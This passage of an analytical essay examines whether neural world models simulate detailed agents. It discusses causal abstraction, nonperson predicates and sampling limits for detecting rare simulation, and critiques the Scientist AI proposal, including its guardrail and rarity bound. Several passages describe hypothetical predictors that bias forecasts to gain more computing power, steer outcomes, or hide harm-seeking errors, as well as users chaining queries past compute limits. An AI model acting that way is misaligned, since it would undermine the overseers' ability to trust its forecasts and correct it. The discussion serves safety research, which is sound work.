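It is easy to tell when COGENT is simulating somebody, because its designers labelled the steps. A neural network has no such labels, so we need a criterion for whether its activity amounts to a given computation. One candidate is causal abstraction, which compares how the network and an algorithm respond to deliberate changes. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the central idea is that the two have the same counterfactual behaviour. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for any system, including a brain, to implement a computation. The condition is

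τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network and ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. This closely resembles the condition πφ = ψπ for merging states, with interventions added.

Suppose we suspect that a network forecasts whether the office worker notices the sign by first working out whether she is tired. To test this, we run it on the sign query with and without the remark about the sick child, then copy the activity that we think represents her tiredness from the first run into the second. If we are right, the sign forecast should fall from 0.45 to 0.17, and the same change should leave the coffee forecast at 0.9. Prakash and colleagues used swaps of this kind in their study of stories about drinks. To show that the network simulates the worker's deliberation,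 we would need similar results for what she sees, remembers and considers, in the right order.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so the test also needs a map that picks out the variable. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find this algorithm in groups of individual neurons, but they found it after rotating the space of the network's activity so that each new axis mixed many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that whether a network implements an algorithm is therefore always relative to a particular alignment between their variables. *Tracking Equivalent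 Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the alignment between a given network and algorithm isn't unique.

If there are no limits on the map, the criterion becomes almost empty. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task can then be matched to any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
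- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, because a layer's activity identifies the input, a complicated enough map can compute the value the algorithm would have at that point. It can then produce activity that leads to the output the algorithm would give, so the map itself carries out the algorithm.

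In experiments, even networks that could not do the task matched the proposed algorithm. Sutter and colleagues used untrained language models with random weights, and sentences in which one person gives something to another. The task is to name the recipient. With flexible maps, the models' responses to interventions matched the algorithm 100% of the time. The match was poor when the test sentences used names that were not in the examples used to train the maps, which suggests that the maps had largely memorised those examples.

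This is a serious problem for claims about detailed agents. Suppose a coarse description and a detailed simulation give the same answers to a certain set of queries about when the office worker goes home. If a network that uses the coarse description meets the other conditions, an unrestricted map will show that it implements the detailed simulation. The claim "nothing running now" would then be false of almost any network that predicts people well.

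Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, rules out most of these contrived matches, but not all. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* how a linear map can link two unrelated directions in a network's activity, one that separates inputs by some feature and one that steers the output. Swapping the feature then changes the output, even if the network never uses the feature that way. In a language model that adds two-digit numbers, they found what looked like a "carry the one" variable. Swapping it changed the tens digit as expected. But when they removed the two dimensions that contained it, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model probably doesn't rely on it, although networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. A researcher might be misled in the same way by an apparent "tired" variable in a model of the office worker.

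A failed search with linear maps doesn't prove that a variable is absent, because a network can store information in a non-linear form. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that store sequences this way.

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem and compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that loose definitions make implementation trivial. They keep the permissive definition because an experimenter could, in principle, use even a contrived map to control the network. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases, which a contrived map is unlikely to do. A child who solves the matching task with the general algorithm, for example, should manage with arrows as well as faces. Likewise, "the network is simulating the office worker" explains the network's behaviour only if the same map keeps working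 on mornings that the researchers didn't use to find it. So for a claim that a model contains no detailed agents to be useful, its author has to specify which maps they tried and on which queries.

Whether Block's table contains a detailed agent also depends on which maps are allowed. The machine keeps track only of its place in the conversation, so it has no separate parts corresponding to what Aunt Bertha believes and what she is considering. With only simple maps, the table therefore contains no detailed agent. An unrestricted map could relabel each place as a complete state of her mind, which would support something like McDermott's view.

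### Holding a hypothesis without running it

In *Nonperson Predicates*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that an AI looking for the most accurate model of a person may find one so detailed that it is itself a person. Such a model would answer yes if asked whether it was conscious, for much the same reason that the original person would. An AI might test trillions of these models and discard those that made bad predictions, which would amount to killing them. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that the models would be too abstract to be conscious.

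Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that returns 1 for every computation that is a person and either 0 or 1 for anything else. A result of 0 guarantees that the computation isn't a person, while a result of 1 leaves the question open. Several tests can be used together, since a 0 from any of them is enough. Yudkowsky hopes that a quick test would clear most of the models an AI needs, so that the AI would use more specific tests only for models of people. An intentional description with a few goals and one value of β seems a good candidate for a 0. But a test that returns 1 for everything meets the definition without clearing any model, and Yudkowsky says that he has no nontrivial test to offer.

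A commenter on the essay asks why the AI can't work this out for itself. To do so, it would have to come to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious.

Yudkowsky first suggested excluding models that are people from the hypotheses the AI may consider. The commenter Psy-Kosh replied that the AI could keep such a hypothesis as long as it didn't run it, so the ban would apply to "methods of considering the hypothesis". Yudkowsky agreed and called the distinction important. For instance, a world model could assign a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that the office worker is afraid of losing her job. It could then use statistics about anxious employees to predict that she will check her email more often, without simulating her worries.

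This may make some forecasts less accurate. To update the probability of the hypothesis, the model needs the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and a detailed simulation may sometimes be the only good way to estimate that. A ban on running simulations would then reduce accuracy most on the queries where refinement helps most. Psy-Kosh also points out that the AI's abstract reasoning about a forbidden hypothesis would itself have to pass the test. Otherwise the AI might reason about a person in such detail that the reasoning became a simulation.

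The test has to classify a computation before it runs. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever show a given behavior. This doesn't rule out a nonperson predicate, which can return 1 for any computation it can't classify, but it is hard to find one that returns 0 often enough to be useful.

### Which reading matters for which concern

Moral status depends mainly on which simulations run. If a detailed simulation of an unhappy person can suffer, it suffers while it runs, and a simulator that nobody starts harms no one. Storage may still matter in some cases, because deleting the saved state of a simulation that has already run might be a kind of death.

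The number of simulations matters more morally than the share of queries that start them. Suppose a service answers a billion queries a day, refines its forecast for 1% of them, and simulates 100 mornings for each refined forecast. It then simulates a billion mornings a day, even though 99% of queries start no simulation. Simulations run during training also count. These numbers don't establish that the simulations have moral status, because a computation could reproduce someone's reasoning step by step without being conscious. Yudkowsky's question about abstract models raises the opposite possibility, that a computation might be conscious without amounting to a detailed agent.

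Safety also depends on what somebody could make the model run. A detailed simulation used to forecast whether the bookkeeper will steal the payment might work out how the bookkeeper would hide the theft, and a user could ask for that plan. People who want to misuse a model choose their queries deliberately, so its record on ordinary queries is little evidence that it is safe. If outsiders can only send queries, the relevant claim is "nothing reachable". If they can copy the model or change its settings, "nothing stored" matters as well, because they could restart a simulator that the developer had disabled. Even "nothing stored" isn't enough if the model can write a new simulator.

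If hard queries might make a Scientist AI simulate an agent's deliberation, its designers need to either show that no query can do this or explain why the simulated agent can't use the answers to pursue its own goals.

Even if all four readings are true, a model may still be dangerous. A version of Block's table that recorded a skilled fraudster's replies would give a user the same advice as the fraudster, without any deliberation.

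## What tests and safety arguments can show about a model that switches

Suppose a developer says that a world model almost always predicts people from their goals and rough rationality instead of simulating them. A tester draws 3,000 queries at random from ordinary use and sees no refinement in any of them. If the model refines a share p of its queries, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p passes 0.001. The tester can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of refinement, which still allows 1,000 refined queries in every million. When a sample contains no cases, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries.

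If one query in 10,000 needs detail about agents, a sample of 3,000 contains 0.3 such queries on average, and about three samples in four contain none. The tester would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one. If a test of 3,000 queries finds no cases, the 95% upper bound on their rate is 0.1%, assuming the tester notices every time the model adds detail. If the test catches only half the cases, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

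*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes the same problem for tests of language models in general. A released model often answers far more queries than its developers tested, so a failure too rare to appear in testing may still appear in use. The paper proposes measuring a continuous quantity that reflects risk on each query and extrapolating from its highest values. A switching model's trigger score might serve as that quantity. Suppose the trigger fires above a score of 4, and that 300 of the 3,000 test queries score above 1, 30 above 2 and 3 above 3. If the pattern continues, about one query in 10,000 will score above 4. But this forecast would be far too low if the hard queries formed a separate group with much higher scores.

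### Where refinement should turn up

Such a group is plausible. An intentional description relies on defaults about what people want and know, and these are least reliable for an unfamiliar agent, such as a new kind of AI system. A learner also has few shortcuts for agents it has rarely met. Strategic agents, which choose actions by predicting what others will do, are hard to predict even when they are familiar, because a small change in their beliefs can reverse the forecast. For example, a negotiator who thinks the other side is bluffing refuses an offer she would otherwise accept. Lapses are an exception to this clustering, since an office worker who misses a changed sign is neither strategic nor unfamiliar.

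Stratified testing divides queries into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose that 1% of queries are about strategic or unfamiliar agents, and that the model adds detail about agents for only 1% of these, or one query in 10,000 overall. If the tester uses 1,500 of the 3,000 test queries on this group, about 15 should trigger the added detail, and the chance that none do is less than one in a million.

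If the tests find no refinement, the 95% upper bounds depend on how the tester divided the queries:

| 3,000 queries, no refinement found | Bound for all queries | Bound for the 1% group |
|---|---|---|
| All drawn at random | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Half from the 1% group, half from the rest | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| All from the 1% group | None | 0.1% |

A random sample includes only about 30 queries from the small group, so its bound for that group is very loose. Splitting the sample between the groups makes that bound almost 50 times tighter but doubles the bound for queries as a whole. This is worthwhile if the guess about where refinement happens is right. Sorting the queries is difficult, because a question about whether a bridge will open next year may not mention the contractor whose decision determines the answer.

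Neither method covers a user who deliberately searches for queries that start a simulation. Testers can search too, and finding one such query would refute a claim that no query can start a simulation. A failed search is weaker evidence, because someone with more time or a better idea might succeed.

### Measuring computation and looking inside

A tester can also measure how much computation each query takes. If a model writes 300 tokens of reasoning about whether the office worker buys coffee and 9,000 about whether a bookkeeper will steal, the second query is worth examining more closely, though the extra tokens could be arithmetic or a long list of precedents. A low measurement can't rule out a detailed simulation, because nobody knows the minimum computation needed to simulate a person in detail. In a network that applies the same layers to every token, the computation in a single pass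 doesn't vary, so measuring it can't show whether the model has switched.

Probes of the network's internal activity could distinguish a simulation from arithmetic, but training a probe requires examples of both. If the model almost never adds detail about agents, testers would have to force it to, perhaps by lowering the penalty on computation, and assume that forced simulations look like spontaneous ones.

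Even an accurate probe can also raise mostly false alarms when refinement is rare. Suppose a probe detects 90% of refinements and raises a false alarm on 1% of other queries. If one query in 10,000 involves refinement, a million queries produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, so the probe is useful mainly for choosing which queries to examine by slower methods.

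A developer could instead prevent refinement by limiting computation. In the office example, a limit of 50 units per query would rule out refinement, which uses 100. The limit would not affect easy queries, but it would raise the loss on each hard one by 0.176 nats. If one query in 10,000 is hard, the average loss rises by less than 0.00002 nats, which no ordinary benchmark would detect. The developer could truthfully report that the limit had almost no effect on average accuracy, even though forecasts about strategic agents had become much worse. Those forecasts may be the most important ones for a system that judges whether somebody's plan is dangerous.

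A user could also get around a limit on each query by asking for one step of the bookkeeper's deliberation at a time and including each answer in the next query. To prevent this, the limit would have to cover a whole series of related queries.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Since tests leave these gaps, a safety argument that doesn't depend on finding every simulation would be valuable. The most developed candidate concerns Scientist AI, a system designed to predict agents without becoming one. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed dividing it into a world model, which generates causal theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI is supposed to be intelligent but have very little ability to act and no goals.

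The proposal gives a reason to expect a model to use descriptions that take little computation by default. The equations of quantum physics apply to large molecules, but solving them takes too much computation. An inference machine with limited resources would therefore rely on the approximations of chemistry, and on those of biology for still larger systems. By the same reasoning, it would usually predict the office worker from her goals rather than from her stream of thought. Bengio and colleagues also note that a finite network can't give the most accurate answer to every query, so they suggest giving the system more time when it answers to find short explanations that reduce its uncertainty. AutoToM enlarges its models for much the same reason, so both methods could miss a wrong answer when the system is confident in it.

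The world model also generates synthetic data to train the inference machine. If its theories cover people, some of this data could come from simulated people. Detailed simulations might then run during training even if the finished system never runs one.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on a component called the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues want its answers to approach a Bayesian posterior, Pₙ, the probability that follows from a broad prior and a fixed set of n observations. Before training, a separate process labels each record as an established fact or something somebody said. The paper gives the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. A model that learns to continue such text may start to repeat the claim, whereas one that learns from records of who made it should instead learn more about those people.

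The Predictor can give a direct estimate, or it can average over explanations that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. For the query about the changed sign and the sick child, the direct estimate might be the coarse model's 0.45. If the Explainer proposes "she is tired", the Predictor can estimate how likely this is and average over the cases where she is tired and where she isn't, which gives the fine model's 0.17.

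Averaging over explanations is a form of refinement, but adding one statement is far from simulating an agent's cognition. A long chain of statements about what the agent sees, what this reminds her of and what she decides would come much closer. The design still lacks a trigger for refinement, because the 2026 paper doesn't specify when the Predictor should estimate directly and when it should use the Explainer.

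### Training without a stake in the outcome

The safety argument relies on consequence-invariant training. Informally, training must never reward or select a Predictor because of what its answers would bring about. This rules out reinforcement learning from real-world results. It also rules out keeping whichever version of the Predictor makes the fewest errors after release, because a Predictor can reduce its errors by changing the world. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) gave the example of a system that biases its predictions so that engineers give it more computing power, which would make its later predictions more accurate.

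The Predictor still has to learn about consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail might cause customers to withdraw their money. Training therefore includes questions about how likely the failure would be if the Predictor gave a certain answer. The Predictor learns what would follow from each answer, but training gives it no reason to prefer one outcome over another.

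Bengio and colleagues state the formal version as a symmetry in which swapping two futures that were equally likely beforehand should make no difference to training. In their example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right, and the Predictor's published forecast sets the probability that it moves right. Any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the true probability. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker toward +5 by forecasting a high chance of "right" whenever the marker was below 5 and a low chance whenever it was above.

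The prior treats left and right alike, so a Predictor that respects the symmetry must give mirror-image forecasts. If it forecasts a 0.75 chance of "right" at +3, it must forecast 0.25 at −3, but steering toward +5 would require 0.75 there too. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer the marker to 0, because that target is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception and add that the protection is only as strong as the symmetries the query language can express. They require the training process to respect the symmetry, since a Predictor that starts with random settings will almost certainly violate it.

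### Why dangerous Predictors should be rare

Training without an incentive to steer could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To limit the damage, the proposal adds a guardrail that withholds an answer if, by the Predictor's own forecasts, releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount. For example, an increase in the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

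A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm by more than the designers accept, compared with giving no answers at all. Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

The proof first groups randomly initialised Predictors by how far their answers are from Pₙ overall. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. The proof is short, and the main question is whether R and C are both small.

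The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 harmful replies to each, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio made the same point with Go. If one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, random play produces 100 good moves in a row with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper presents the chatbot figure as an illustration and doesn't assume independence in its theorem.

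The argument for a small C is that training has no signal that points towards the dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they share a feature that it rewards.

This argument allows the Predictor to contain detailed agents. In the 2026 paper, an honest Predictor "models others' planning, deception, and instrumental behavior", and the posterior may include models of malicious agents. Their goals must appear as facts to predict and must not determine which answer the Predictor gives. On this account, the Predictor could simulate the bookkeeper in full and remain safe, provided that it reported the chance of theft accurately.

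Fornasiere and colleagues add a separate protection against misuse. Public users could ask only for facts, not for how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. This would block one obvious way to trigger a simulation, but questions like the one about the bridge depend on agents without naming them. The guardrail also has to predict how people will respond to an answer, so the system would still have to process internally the kind of question that public users can't ask.

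### Agents that act on being simulated

A critic can argue that accurate prediction itself brings the danger back. Much of what happens in the world depends on agents, so a good world model has to represent them. Some of those agents would behave differently if they thought they were in a simulation, perhaps to influence whoever reads the result. An accurate model would reproduce this behaviour, so its forecasts might partly reflect what the simulated agents want the reader to believe.

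Suppose a bookkeeper wants to steal from a firm and knows that it will leave a payment unsupervised only if a world model predicts honesty. The bookkeeper decides to act honestly in any situation that might be a simulation. If the simulation is perfect, the real bookkeeper can't tell that the situation is real and has to act honestly too, so the prediction is correct. The bookkeeper can steal only after noticing some clue that the simulation lacks, such as the smell of the office. This kind of manipulation therefore depends on a flaw in the model, but every simulation of a person that is practical to run will have flaws.

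An intentional description gives the bookkeeper much less opportunity to mislead the forecaster. The model can record that the bookkeeper wants to look honest to a forecaster, and raise the estimated chance of theft accordingly, without simulating the bookkeeper's search for clues. The objection therefore applies mainly to refined queries, but strategic agents are among the most likely to trigger refinement.

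A related worry is that the Predictor as a whole might come to choose its answers for their effects, which would make it a consequentialist. One commenter on the online essay *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that developers normally fit predictors to past observations and extrapolate, so the predictors have no goal to pursue. Another responds that the model that best fits the data may itself be a consequentialist, because systems that select actions for their results are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

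Bengio and colleagues answer both worries with an argument about coordinated deviations from Pₙ. If the evidence supports the existence of a hidden strategic agent, the posterior should include that agent and the harm it might do, which raises the estimated risk and makes the guardrail withhold more answers. If instead something inside the Predictor is trying to cause harm, it has to make the Predictor consistently underestimate risk on many queries. Training would penalise those answers for departing from Pₙ, and few Predictors would contain the necessary pattern by chance.

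This is a good reply to the worry that a harmful goal might arise at random. It is less convincing for simulated agents, because training rewards accurate models of people, including manipulative ones. If the Predictor uses its model of a manipulative person for many queries, one flaw could bias all the answers in the same direction. The flaw would still reduce accuracy, so the strength of the reply depends on how strongly training penalises errors on those queries.

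### Where switching strains the argument

The accuracy argument depends on the Predictor converging to Pₙ on typical queries, so that it makes large errors on a vanishing share of the queries it receives. Errors on rare queries can still persist for a long time. If one query in 10,000 needs a detailed model of an agent, a Predictor could be confidently wrong on every such query and still make no confident errors on the other 99.99%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence on rare queries may remain after any finite amount of training.

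One proposal for protecting the guardrail is to require a minimum weight for safety queries in training. This helps a great deal if designers also make sure the hard cases are well represented. Suppose safety queries make up 10% of training, but only one in 1,000 of them needs a detailed model of an agent. Hard safety queries are then only one in 10,000 overall, so errors on them barely affect the training objective. The 2026 paper warns that the rarity argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that the objective hardly penalises. A switching Predictor's errors on rare hard queries could be of this kind.

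Switching also makes it more likely that errors have a common cause. In the chatbot example, an intentional description might represent every user as roughly rational and so underestimate how much a flattering reply could harm a vulnerable user. If the trigger for adding detail never fires on such conversations, this one gap could produce all 10,000 misjudgments. If one Predictor in 100 has such a trigger, the share of dangerous Predictors is about 0.01 rather than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, even though none of them has a harmful goal. The theorem still holds, but it is little reassurance when R is 0.01.

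Adding an incentive to save computation could cause another problem. The 2026 paper requires a training objective whose only best solution is Pₙ. In the office example, a penalty of 0.002 nats per unit of computation outweighs the gain from refinement, so the best solution is to leave the forecast at 0.45 when the right answer is 0.17. The penalty doesn't depend on the forecast's consequences, so training could remain consequence-invariant and still favor the wrong answer. Designers could avoid this by training both modes for accuracy alone and putting the choice between them in separate code that others can inspect.

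The choice of mode also affects what an auditor can see. When the Predictor uses the Explainer, it can return the statements behind its answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes a false assurance of safety harder to produce, because each step has to be consistent with the rest. A direct estimate comes without these statements, so if the trigger wrongly chooses one, the auditor gets a less accurate answer and no explanation for it. Using the Explainer for every guardrail query would avoid this, and the extra computation may well be worthwhile when the possible harm is severe.

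Other safeguards can catch errors that the Predictor misses. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also has partly independent controls. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if both miss the same actions because they rely on the same coarse description of people. A second copy of the Predictor with the same trigger would add little.

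Bengio and colleagues also propose a way to test their rarity claim. Researchers would train Predictors from many random starting points, group them by how well they fit the objective, and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. For a switching Predictor, the search should concentrate on strategic agents and on queries that do not activate the trigger. The experiment cannot be run until there are Predictors to test. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero, the non-profit organisation Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
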